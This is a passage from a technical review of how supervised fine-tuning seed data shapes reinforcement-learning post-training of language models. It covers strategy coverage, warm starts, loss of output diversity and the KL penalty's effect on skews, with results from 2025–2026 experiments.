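Krishnamurthy and colleagues used seed examples of two to five steps in an invented arithmetic. After SFT, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved about 80% of new problems of the same length, whether it was trained on the forward, backward or mixed seed. With the forward seed, it solved nearly all the problems that asked for the result, but only 60–65% of those that asked for the starting number. With the backward seed, it solved nearly 100% of the starting-number problems and 55–60% of the others. The model trained on the mixed seed could reason in both directions but chose between them more or less at random, so it often chose the wrong one for the problem.

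RL then used harder problems of six to nine steps. On new problems of this length, accuracy levelled off at about 60% for the forward-only models and 50% for the backward-only models, while all three runs from the mixed seed reached at least 95%. For each single-strategy model, the gap comes from one type of problem.

| Seed | Finding the result: after SFT, then after RL | Finding the starting number: after SFT, then after RL |
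|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1%, 99.3% | 10.7%, 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9%, 11.6% | 38.9%, 96.0% |
| Mixed | 64.3%, 97.1% | 27.1%, 94.1% |

RL made the suitable strategy nearly perfect when the seed contained it, but achieved nothing when the seed contained only the other one. Most of the correct answers behind the scores of around 11% were probably lucky guesses, since the answer is always one of eleven symbols and a random guess is right 9% of the time. At a score of 11%, about 60% of groups of eight contain a correct answer, but rewarding a lucky guess doesn't teach a method. On tasks with few possible answers, pass@k can therefore make coverage look better than it is.

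The mixed-seed models learned within about 40 steps which strategy suited which type of problem, and kept getting better at carrying out each strategy long after that. The two gains can be separated. When RL used only short problems like those in the seed, the mixed-seed model's accuracy on longer ones rose from 47.0% to 60.0%, mostly through better choices of strategy. When RL included long problems, accuracy on them reached 95.7%.

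The overall share of forward solutions stayed near one half throughout RL, even as RL replaced a nearly random assignment of strategies to problems with a nearly perfect one. Counting strategies before and after RL would have missed this change. The share equation fits this result if we apply it to each type of problem separately, because forward reasoning succeeds more often on one type and less often on the other. Krishnamurthy and colleagues contrast their result with earlier experiments in which RL settled on a single format for everything.

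RL on the tilted prompts, in which 75% or 90% of the problems suited forward reasoning, also led to nearly perfect accuracy. The model still matched strategy to problem, so its share of forward solutions followed the tilt. This skew came from the RL prompts, not the seed. The same model would show a different share on different questions, so a developer should measure shares on prompts like those users will send. A tilt in the prompts is fairly harmless as long as each type of problem still appears, because no reward helps preserve a strategy that no RL prompt requires.

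Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested what happens when the seed lacks a skill. They chained short problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. When the seed included two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. When the seed had no chains, the same RL brought no improvement, although the model could solve the individual parts.

RL could thus repair an even mix of badly assigned strategies but couldn't supply an absent one. In these experiments each strategy made up none, half or all of the seed, so we don't know how small a share would be enough. A strategy that the model uses 5% of the time appears in about a third of groups of eight, so RL might well repair a lopsided mix too, though more slowly. Variety in the seed also seems to help outside invented arithmetic. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) reports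 that, for a fixed number of examples, choosing more varied solution routes raises the share of new problems that the model can solve after RL.

### When a rare action appears but RL does not repair it

Coverage is necessary, but a medical simulation shows that it may not be enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) trained MedGemma, Google's four-billion-parameter medical model, to question a simulated patient with chest or abdominal pain and then choose an action. The model loses 0.03 points for each question, and its score for the final action depends on how ill the patient is.

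In one experiment, high-risk patients were deliberately removed from the seed data. When all of them were removed, the model never chose emergency treatment. When 30% were kept, it chose emergency treatment in 21% of sampled conversations, so about 85% of groups of eight conversations would include it at least once. RL still did not reliably fix how the model handled emergencies. The average score also hid the fault, since one model with a biased seed averaged +0.337 over all patients but −0.285 on the high-risk ones.

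This may be partly because emergencies are rare among the patients as well as in the seed. They made up 14 of the 200 test cases, so a model can collect most of the available reward while handling them badly. The disincentive to ask questions probably adds to the problem. Murphy and Saenz designed the task so that several findings are needed to justify emergency treatment, and the best possible strategy asks about four questions. When they ran RL on the original MedGemma with a reward only for the outcome, the average number of questions fell from 2.5 to 1.8. RL has to sample a whole successful conversation, including the questions that reveal the emergency, and the 21% figure covers only the last step. Most of their experiments used a single training run and few high-risk patients, so they show that this failure can happen but not how often it does.

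### Warm starts from cloned solutions

A seed can also contain too much of one task shape. This can easily happen when a model is fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions to the tasks that RL will use. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, compared this kind of warm start with one of their own. They trained Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, a small NVIDIA model, to handle airline bookings and shop orders for simulated customers.

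Critique-augmented agentic fine-tuning (CAFT) starts from a small model's own attempts. A stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, marks each wrong step, explains the mistake and gives the correct action. The small model then learns to produce the explanation and the correction with the wrong step still in its context. On tasks held out from training, the original model succeeded 47.8% of the time, the model trained to imitate Gemma's solutions 53.3%, and the CAFT model 60.3%.

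Zeng and colleagues then ran the same 300 steps of GRPO from all three. The cloned model earned more reward on the training tasks than the model without SFT, but it lost the lead it had before RL and ended up no better on the held-out tasks. The CAFT model finished about 5% ahead of both, and it matched the best held-out result of the model without SFT after only about 60 steps.

Zeng and colleagues hypothesize that cloning teaches the model patterns specific to the training tasks, which RL then amplifies. This fits the share equation, because a pattern that works only on the training tasks has a high success rate there, and its failures elsewhere never enter the reward. But the comparison involved only one model, and CAFT used the same training tasks, so familiarity with them can't be the whole explanation. Cloning also used a learning rate about three times as high, which may have tied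 the model more closely to its examples. A better test would use a seed of cloned solutions to tasks that RL doesn't use.

On WebShop, a simulated online store, cloning hurt performance even before RL. Gemma bought a suitable product 53% of the time. Three smaller models did so 24–43% of the time before fine-tuning on Gemma's examples and only 15–19% afterward, because they copied its searching without its decision to stop and kept searching until they ran out of turns. A shopping example can contain many searches and clicks but only one purchase, so the imbalance between steps within each example may be part of the cause.

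### Does RL select strategies or build them?

Leaving a strategy out of the seed would matter less if RL could develop it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge, but some did emerge in other controlled experiments from 2026. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new strategy and partly about how much the model must already be able to do.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue for selection in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with RL on 48,000 mathematics problems, then compared it with the base model on 240 questions, taking 16 answers per question from each. A language model sorted the answers by route, the main idea behind each solution. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 with RL. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers followed a route that none of the base model's 16 answers to that question used.

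Those routes need not be new. If the base model takes a route 5% of the time, 16 samples will miss it 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show that even a large increase in the range of solvable problems is compatible with pure selection. In their theory, a model first picks a strategy $z$ from a fixed library and then writes an answer. For a new prompt $x'$, let $S(x')$ be the strategies that get the most support from similar training prompts. As the KL penalty becomes very small, RL leads to

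$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(z\mid x')=\frac{\pi_0(z\mid x')}{\pi_0(S(x')\mid x')}\quad\text{for } z\in S(x'),$$

and to zero for every other strategy. Here $\pi_0$ is the policy before RL, so the surviving strategies keep their original proportions. If a rare but valid strategy survives, the model can solve problems that it almost never solved before. If no valid strategy for the new prompt survives, it loses an ability that it had. This is also how a skewed set of RL prompts could do lasting damage, by suppressing strategies that only other tasks need.

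On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. But on many mathematics tests, pass@1 rose while pass@1024 fell. Since the theory assumes a fixed library, it can't rule out that RL sometimes adds to that library. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) also provides evidence for selection. In its experiments with agents that search for information, RL shifted probability among the base model's existing strategies without adding much to them, while SFT sharply reduced their variety.

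The best evidence that RL can build new strategies comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small model from scratch on a game in which each rule allows a letter to be replaced with a string, or the string with the letter. In RL, the model had to reduce a long string to a particular letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time would exceed that limit, so the model needed shortcuts that merged several steps into one, and pretraining had included none. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL on only easier problems, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check that it solved them with valid merged steps.

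They also tried fine-tuning the model repeatedly on its own correct answers. In the idealized single-question case, this gives the same result as RL, but here the model improved faster than with RL at first, then stalled. Correct answers in this game can contain invalid steps, and fine-tuning copies those too. GRPO also learns from failed answers, so it discourages steps that are more common in failed answers to a prompt than in correct answers to the same prompt.

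Whether RL developed shortcuts depended on how the pretraining data arranged the single steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared two pretraining sets with about the same share of shrinking steps, which often followed each other in chains in one set and were more scattered in the other. RL developed shortcuts much more readily after pretraining on the chained set. Two seed datasets can therefore have the same share of a feature and still differ in what RL can develop from them.

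A second experiment trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. SFT taught it to remove one gate at a time. At four levels of difficulty where these gate-by-gate solutions were too long, the SFT model rarely succeeded in 1,024 attempts, whereas the RL model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. On seven of nine circuits, the RL model also correctly used a simplification that neither SFT nor RL had required. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included Boolean algebra, so this experiment is less conclusive than the game about where the strategies came from, even though the researchers gave the gates meaningless names.

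RL can build a new strategy by reinforcing its parts. Suppose a hard problem needs three shortcuts, and the model makes each one independently with probability 5%. It will solve the problem about once in 8,000 attempts, so 1,024 attempts will probably all fail. Easier problems that need only one shortcut give RL plenty of successes to reinforce. If each shortcut becomes 80% likely, the model will solve the hard problem about half the time, although RL may never have rewarded a solution to it. Whether RL has built something new depends on whether we count complete solutions or shortcuts, since the model already made each shortcut occasionally. On this account, a seed can leave out a complete strategy as long as the model sometimes produces the parts and some RL problems reward them separately.

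*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found that knowing individual operations isn't always enough for a model to learn to combine them through RL. The study used two operations on five-digit strings, one that moves the first digit to the end and one that adds three to the first digit. Qu fine-tuned three small models on both operations, in some cases adding 100 or 300 examples that combined them. The test problems required two to four operations in sequence. The table gives pass@1 on new problems before and after the same RL, which rewarded only complete solutions.

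| Seed | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate operations only | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 47.6% | 0%, then 0% |
| With 100 combined examples | 6.4%, then 45.2% | 54.8%, then 97.9% | 4.6%, then 31.1% |
| With 300 combined examples | 75.1%, then 98.8% | 96.0%, then 98.9% | 19.2%, then 86.8% |

All three models could carry out each operation almost perfectly before RL. In the first row, none solved a single test problem in 64 attempts. Gemma still improved, and Qu attributed this to the training prompts, 6 of which, out of 2,000, Gemma could solve at least once in 64 attempts before RL. Across all the prompts, that could be as few as one success in about 21,000 samples. But a prompt that the model solves once in 64 attempts has about a 12% chance of producing at least one success in a group of eight. A few such prompts were enough to start the learning, so an average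 over prompts, or a score on a separate test, can miss the prompts that make learning possible.

This may also explain why experiments on combining skills disagree. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that RL achieved nothing on their chained problems without examples in the seed, and they acknowledge that this conflicts with earlier evidence that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Gemma and the two Qwen models differed in the same way under identical training, depending on whether a few complete solutions turned up by chance.

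Selection and discovery can also occur in the same run. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) observed both in chess-playing models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the SFT model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. Under the share equation for a single question, a wrong answer can only lose probability. But these were test puzzles, so the changes came from rewards on other puzzles, where similar moves may have been right. RL could strengthen a bad habit from the seed in the same way, on questions where the model almost never samples the alternative.

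## How RL narrows what a model says

When several kinds of answer are equally correct, the reward doesn't favor any of them, yet RL often leaves a model with fewer kinds than before. This matters when the seed data is skewed because the kinds that remain are often the ones that earlier training made common. SFT also narrows what a model says, and it accounted for most of the loss of variety in two families of open models that researchers measured after every training stage.

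### Why common correct answers crowd out rare ones

The share equation keeps equally correct answers in their original proportions, but Rad and colleagues found that under GRPO the common ones can crowd out the rare. A plain policy gradient has the same effect, and there the reason is easy to see. Suppose a model gives each possible answer $i$ to a question a score $\theta_i$, and turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$ by exponentiating them and rescaling the total to one. If $R_i$ is the answer's reward, 1 or 0, and $A$ is the model's accuracy on the question, training changes each score at the rate

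$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=p_i(R_i-A).$$

The factor $p_i$ appears because RL has to sample an answer before it can reinforce it. For two correct answers $a$ and $b$, it follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}=(1-A)(p_a-p_b),$$

which is positive whenever $a$ is more common than $b$. RL reinforces the common answer more often, draws the next batch of samples from the updated model, and so reinforces it more often still. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the rare answer eventually shrinks even though it never fails.

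Suppose the model gives one correct answer to a question 40% of the time, a second correct answer 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. At first, both correct answers become more common as the wrong one declines. But by the time accuracy reaches 99%, the model gives the first answer about 96% of the time and the second about 3%. The share equation would have kept their ratio at four to one, which gives 79% and 20%.

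Chance in sampling also reduces variety. A rare correct answer is missing from many groups of rollouts, and an update from such a group can reinforce only other answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes narrowing to this randomness together with a gap in the objective. GRPO's reward is the same however probability is divided among the correct answers, so nothing in the objective restores the probability that an answer loses by chance.

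A model's answers also become more alike when it stops making mistakes, and that variety isn't worth restoring. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore defines collapse using only correct answers. It sorts them by method and computes the effective number of methods, $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution over methods. This number is 1 for a single method and 2 for two equally common methods. If the two correct answers in the example use different methods, the effective number falls from 1.65 to 1.15.

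Experiments that measure only correct answers do find narrowing. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) includes a network-colouring puzzle with six valid solutions. As RL (here with verifiable rewards, or RLVR) made the model more accurate, its correct answers concentrated increasingly on one of the six. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), GRPO reduced the variety of a Qwen2.5 model's correct answers on all six sets of mathematics problems, by all three measures used. On school word problems, the measure based on embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) fell by half.

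### The squeezing effect

In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) analyse a case where losing the rarer of two methods does harm, because some questions need it. In their model, a solution is a path from one statement to the next, and pretraining has fixed the probability of each step. A path is easy if all its steps are likely and hard if at least one is unlikely. For example, to decide whether 3.9 is larger than 3.11, a language model might compare the digits from left to right, which is an easy path, or do the subtraction, which is a hard one. Both work here, but only calculation can settle whether 0.8 + 3.1 is larger than 2.11 + 1.0.

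When a likely and an unlikely step branch off from the same statement, the unlikely step leads to a correct answer on fewer questions, so its advantage is lower. RL also samples it less often. For both reasons, its probability relative to the likely step falls with every update. Bu and colleagues prove that PPO, GRPO and two simpler algorithms, all without a KL penalty, eventually push the probability of every hard path arbitrarily close to zero. The model then fails the questions that only hard paths can solve. They call this the squeezing effect.

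They also simulated two small tasks and trained on one of them. Before RL, 21.7% of attempts at that task followed a valid easy path, 8.1% followed a valid hard one, and the rest were invalid. After PPO, the figures were 91.8% and 5.4%, so hard paths fell from 27% to 6% of valid solutions. On the untrained task, valid solutions fell from 21% to 3% of attempts. In another run, the algorithm discarded samples of paths that were already common. Hard paths then made up 26% of valid solutions, which supports the explanation, although a third of attempts still failed after the same number of training steps.

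Bu and colleagues' theorem depends on the assumption that a valid path's chance of being correct for a question is proportional to how likely the model is to take it. This assumption makes common methods better than rare ones, so the theorem doesn't cover cases where the common method is worse. They describe the setting as a toy model and don't claim that it applies directly to large language models.

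### Which format wins in Echo Chamber

An experiment from April 2025 did separate frequency from quality. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained language models from scratch, so they knew exactly which solutions each model had seen. Besides general mathematical text, the pretraining data contained up to three sets of problems with solutions, each in a recognisable format:

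- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems, solved by short Python functions that GPT-3.5 wrote.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems, with Python solutions between special tags, from the open model Mixtral.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems, which Llama 3.1 405B solved in ordinary language.

Zhao and colleagues mixed the data in pretraining and then ran RL on the pretrained models with no SFT stage, so applying their findings to SFT seeds is an extrapolation. The RL questions came from GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, and the reward depended only on the final answer. Most runs used PPO.

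With all three sets in the mixture, a 150-million-parameter model wrote almost only TinyGSM functions by the end of its first epoch, or pass through the RL questions. Its accuracy rose fastest during the same period. The other mixtures also led to a single format, but which one depended on the data and the size of the model. The table shows three cases.

| Model and solution data | Format after RL | Most common before RL? | Most accurate before RL? |
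|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters, TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | No, 28% against 62% | Yes |
| 150 million parameters, TinyGSM and eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | Yes | No |
| One billion parameters, all three sets | Ordinary language | No, least common | No |

In most of the 150-million-parameter runs, the format with the highest accuracy before RL became dominant. This agrees with the share equation for habits shared across questions. Doubling the passes over OpenMathInstruct1 reversed the outcome, although the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. The resulting model was less accurate than the one with four passes, and its accuracy fell further towards the end of RL. GRPO and PPO led to the same dominant format for both mixtures, so the results are unlikely to be a fluke of a single run.

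Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode but don't explain it. A common format may produce more correct answers even if it is less accurate. With a 62% share against TinyGSM's 28%, OpenMathInstruct1 produces more correct answers unless TinyGSM is at least 2.2 times as accurate, and the plain policy gradient favours correct answers that are already common. The extra passes may also have given the model more room to improve in the OpenMathInstruct1 format during RL.

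The billion-parameter model converged on a format that was neither the most common nor the most accurate at the start, probably because that format had room to improve. The model's final accuracy was higher than that of the smaller model with the same pretraining data, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at solving problems in ordinary language. RL can therefore replace the most common format with another, often a more accurate one, but that accuracy may develop only during training. A pilot run on a small model can mislead because a larger model may converge on a different format.

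RL also narrowed features of the output that had no obvious bearing on the reward. Zhao and colleagues pretrained one model on TinyGSM alone, where solutions repeat the question in a comment that opens with either single or double quotation marks. The program runs equally well with either. The model used a mixture before RL and consistently used one kind afterwards. This narrowing had no effect on the reward, unless that kind happened to accompany better solutions.

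A variant called expert iteration supports the idea that repeated sampling from the updated model drives the convergence. The researchers sampled 64 answers per question, kept the correct ones, removed duplicates and fine-tuned on the rest. They repeated this cycle but always restarted the fine-tuning from the original model. Even after a similar number of training examples, the model showed only a mild preference for one format, and it was less accurate than after PPO. However, expert iteration also differs from PPO in removing duplicates, which takes away some of the advantage of common answers.

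In the first run, with all three sets, accuracy on a single attempt rose by the end of RL, while pass@64 fell slightly. A stronger KL penalty kept pass@64 stable. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute such declines to training on questions that the model can already solve. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of eight already has a pass@64 of 99.98% on that question. More training on it can't noticeably raise pass@64, but still concentrates probability on the favoured solutions. They caution that a lower average doesn't prove that RL taught the model nothing new. For example, pass@64 for the billion-parameter models in *Echo Chamber* improved on competition problems much harder than the RL questions.

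The GSM8K questions are all of one general type, so a single format can work for all of them. The problems in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' study needed two strategies, and RL preserved both. RL probably narrows a seeded mixture most readily when its parts are interchangeable, as lists and prose often are.

### Variety lost at each stage of Olmo 3

*Echo Chamber* has no SFT stage to compare with RL. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made that comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* using Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the training data and a copy of the model after every stage. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and contested questions. They measured diversity mainly by the average distance in meaning between two answers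 to the same prompt, calculated from embeddings.

Olmo 3 Think reasons at length before it answers, and its SFT data is about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, and its 2.2 million examples come from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models. Both went through SFT, DPO and RL with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models went through only RL, starting from the pretrained base model. The table gives changes in variety in percentage points, with the base model's variety set to 100%.

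| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Two conclusions from these figures need qualifying: that SFT on a few teachers' answers is the main cause of narrowing, and that RL causes almost none of it.

Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. The Think model had only 38% of the base model's variety left, and Instruct's SFT raised that to 62%. The table lists this stage as a loss of 38 points because it compares the result with the base model, but the stage actually added 24 points. Karouzos and colleagues credit the broader data, though they note that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own. Either way, SFT can increase the variety of a narrow model. We can't tell from the table how much variety the base model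 would have lost if it had been trained directly on Instruct's examples.

The RL-Zero result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because RL changed these models much less than the full pipeline changed Think and Instruct. On GSM8K, the base model answered 56% of questions correctly on one attempt, the RL-Zero models 50–61%, Instruct 80% and Think 93%. In creative writing, the RL-Zero models were about as varied as the base model, but a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only half the time. RL that improved the models as much as the full pipeline did might have reduced variety more.

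RL's effect also varied by task, which the averages obscure. On GSM8K, RL reduced Instruct's variety by 37 points, which, judging by the per-task figures, accounts for about half of its average five-point loss. Instruct's answers to these problems still varied considerably when RL began, and a verifiable reward for mathematics applies directly to them. Think had already lost 70% of the base model's variety on the same problems before RL, which then had almost no effect. On most tasks, RL slightly increased Think's variety of meaning. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the model had room to explore because its variety was already at its minimum.

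Variety of wording and variety of meaning sometimes changed in opposite directions. Over the whole pipeline, the phrasing of Think's stories became much more varied while their content became more alike. The RL stage made wording more uniform on nearly all tasks, including many where meaning became more varied. If a skew is in phrasing, measuring only variety of meaning could therefore miss the narrowing entirely.

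Karouzos and colleagues also estimated how much of the loss of variety came from removing errors, by comparing the drop among correct answers with the drop among all answers. On tasks with explicit formatting instructions, the drop among correct answers was 83% as large, so most of the loss was real narrowing. The figure was 57–64% in mathematics, 38% for one set of programming tasks and less than 10% for another, though Think's correct programs had become more alike by a measure of program structure. These estimates compare the base model with the finished ones, so they don't separate the effects of SFT, DPO and RL.

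The narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling several answers and taking a majority vote. On GSM8K, a vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve from 93%, but its answers were also nearly identical, so the extra samples added little independent information. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, voting made every model worse, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

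Two choices of method limit the results further. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning from Think's outputs and compared only the final answers, so RL may have narrowed the reasoning without affecting the measure. They also sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, a setting that controls how random the sampling is, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. Using the same temperature is fair, but the losses might differ at the settings people use.

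### When SFT leaves RL too little to explore

If SFT removes most of the variety, RL has less to choose from. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, ran into this when they tried to teach Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. They had solutions to these problems, and the obvious plan was to fine-tune the model on those solutions before RL.

After many passes over the solutions, the model had memorized them and began RL with low entropy. It gave nearly all the probability to one token at each step, so its rollouts hardly differed. Stopping early left entropy high, but the model could no longer write reliably in its own style or in that of the solutions. Low entropy is especially damaging on hard problems, because rollouts that begin almost identically tend to fail together, which leaves GRPO without a training signal.

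Qu and colleagues also tried a warm start with examples closer to the model's usual style. They gave the model only the opening of each written solution, let it continue, and kept the continuations that reached the right answer. When RL started from the model fine-tuned on these examples, entropy collapsed and stayed low, and the model solved virtually no more hard problems than it did with RL without the warm start. Filtering a model's own correct answers may therefore not protect against narrowing.

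The solutions did help when Qu and colleagues used them without SFT. They put a short opening of the solution in the prompt as a hint, ran RL on a mixture of prompts with and without hints, and then tested the model without hints. It solved 42.5% of the hard problems within 16 attempts, compared with 32.9% after RL without hints. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes between failing to start on a valid line of solution and failing to complete it. A hint supplies the start and leaves the rest to the model, so RL can reinforce the model's own successful continuations.

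These results come from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that had already been post-trained and could write long solutions before the experiment began. They don't contradict the benefits of SFT for a model that still has to learn a usable format. Qwen3-4B-Instruct probably learned little about format from the examples, while fitting them closely removed some of the alternatives that RL needed.

### Which stage narrows, and with which data

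A second set of measurements, on the earlier model OLMo 2, avoids the problem with Instruct's starting point because OLMo 2's SFT started from the base model. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) gave a separate language model ten answers to the same prompt and measured how hard the last one was to predict from the others. They reduced the score for incoherent text so that nonsense wouldn't count as variety. On 150 general instructions, the average score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RL. SFT accounts for about three-quarters of the total drop and RL for less than 3%. On a smaller set of prompts chosen to invite varied answers, the shares were 63% and 5%.

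This makes it more likely that SFT narrows a model's answers to general prompts more than the later stages do. It doesn't show that RL generally has little effect on variety, because OLMo 2's RL used verifiable rewards, and most requests for advice or a story have no answer that a program can check. The Olmo 3 results on GSM8K are better evidence of what RL does where its reward applies. There, one stage of RL reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to over a third of the base model's.

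Which stage narrows the model's output more depends on the data. SFT narrows it most when a few teachers wrote the answers, and this extends to tasks for which RL has no reward. RL narrows it most when the questions have checkable answers and the model still has several interchangeable ways to reach them, as in *Echo Chamber*. A developer who fine-tunes on one teacher's answers may see almost no further narrowing during RL because little variety is left. If the developer broadens the seed to include several formats, RL may still reduce them to one, and the developer can't tell which from their starting shares alone.

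## How the KL penalty ties the policy to the seed

The KL penalty usually keeps the policy close to the SFT model, which helps prevent narrowing but also preserves the seed's skews. The formula for the optimal policy under the penalty gives the share of a skew that should remain for any β.

### The odds rule

For a single prompt, RL with the penalty maximizes $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Writing the KL divergence as an average over the policy's answers and collecting the terms gives

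$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\pi(y)-\log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}\big)\Big].$$

The quantity in the inner brackets becomes a probability distribution once we divide it by its total over all answers, $Z$:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective is then $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z$. The last term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels and leaves

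$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the two answers earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their odds are the same as in the reference model. This holds for every positive β, so a developer can't remove a skew between equally rewarded answers by weakening the penalty.

When the rewards differ, the result depends heavily on β. Suppose the SFT model opens 90% of its answers with "Certainly" and 10% with "The", and the reward is 0.1 higher for every answer that opens with "The". The odds of "Certainly" start at 9 and end at $9e^{-0.1/\beta}$. The share of answers that open with "Certainly" ends near 88% at β = 0.5, 77% at β = 0.1 and 6% at β = 0.02. The two openings are equally common when β is about 0.046.

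A rarer phrasing needs a larger reward advantage to become as likely as the alternative. If it starts at 1 in 10,000, its reward must be higher by $\beta\ln 9{,}999$, or about 9.2β. At β = 0.1 that is 0.92, nearly the whole difference between a right and a wrong answer under a 0/1 reward. At β = 0.001 it is less than 0.01. The formula describes the optimum, but RL still has to sample the phrasing, which at its starting rate would appear in only about one in 600 groups of sixteen rollouts.

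These figures assume that every answer with the rarer opening earns 0.1 more, as might happen with a reward model that scores "Certainly" lower. A difference in accuracy can have a different effect. In the earlier example, where 50% of lists and 60% of prose answers are correct, the optimum shifts probability from wrong answers to correct ones of both kinds, so even the weakest penalty leaves lists at 88% of answers, the same limit as under the share equation. That equation's solution after $t$ units of training equals the KL optimum with β = 1/t, so on a single question the penalty has the same effect as stopping training early.

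If each format's success rate stays fixed across many questions, and RL can change only how often the model uses each format, the average gap of 0.1 in success rate enters the odds rule directly. Lists then make up 77% or 6% of answers after training, depending on β.

### A narrow target

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the optimum of the KL-regularized objective is often a narrow policy, so even perfect optimization would lose variety. Researchers often attribute this loss to how RL algorithms search. When β is small and rewards vary, tiny reward differences determine which answers the optimal policy favors. At β = 0.001, a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the reference model's odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by more than $10^{43}$. When all correct answers earn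 the same reward, the optimal policy keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model, including any skew.

The odds rule was tested in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. One good region earned a reward of 0.75, and another earned 1 but was about seven times less likely under the reference policy. The rule predicts that the preference switches from the first region to the second as β falls below about 0.132, and in the simulation the switch occurred somewhere between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

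They also tested a language model, asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that is either 1 or 2 and rewarding both answers equally. Across a range of KL penalties, all but one of the ordinary RL runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. The odds rule explains why RL doesn't even out the preference, but not why the other answer disappears, since the optimal policy keeps the base model's odds.

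The size of the penalty probably explains some of this. If a policy starts at 90:10 and loses the rarer answer completely, its KL divergence from the reference is $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.1. At β = 0.001, the resulting penalty is about one ten-thousandth of the reward for a correct answer. The optimum still has the original odds, but total collapse scores almost as well, so chance and the crowding-out effect of plain policy gradients can easily cause it. The usual penalty is also an average over the policy's own samples, so once the policy has nearly stopped producing an answer, few samples remain through which the penalty could restore it.

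### Reversing the KL divergence

The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the reverse KL. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference model's answers and becomes very large if the policy stops giving an answer that the reference model gives often. Textbooks therefore describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering, and switching from reverse to forward KL seems a natural way to prevent narrowing.

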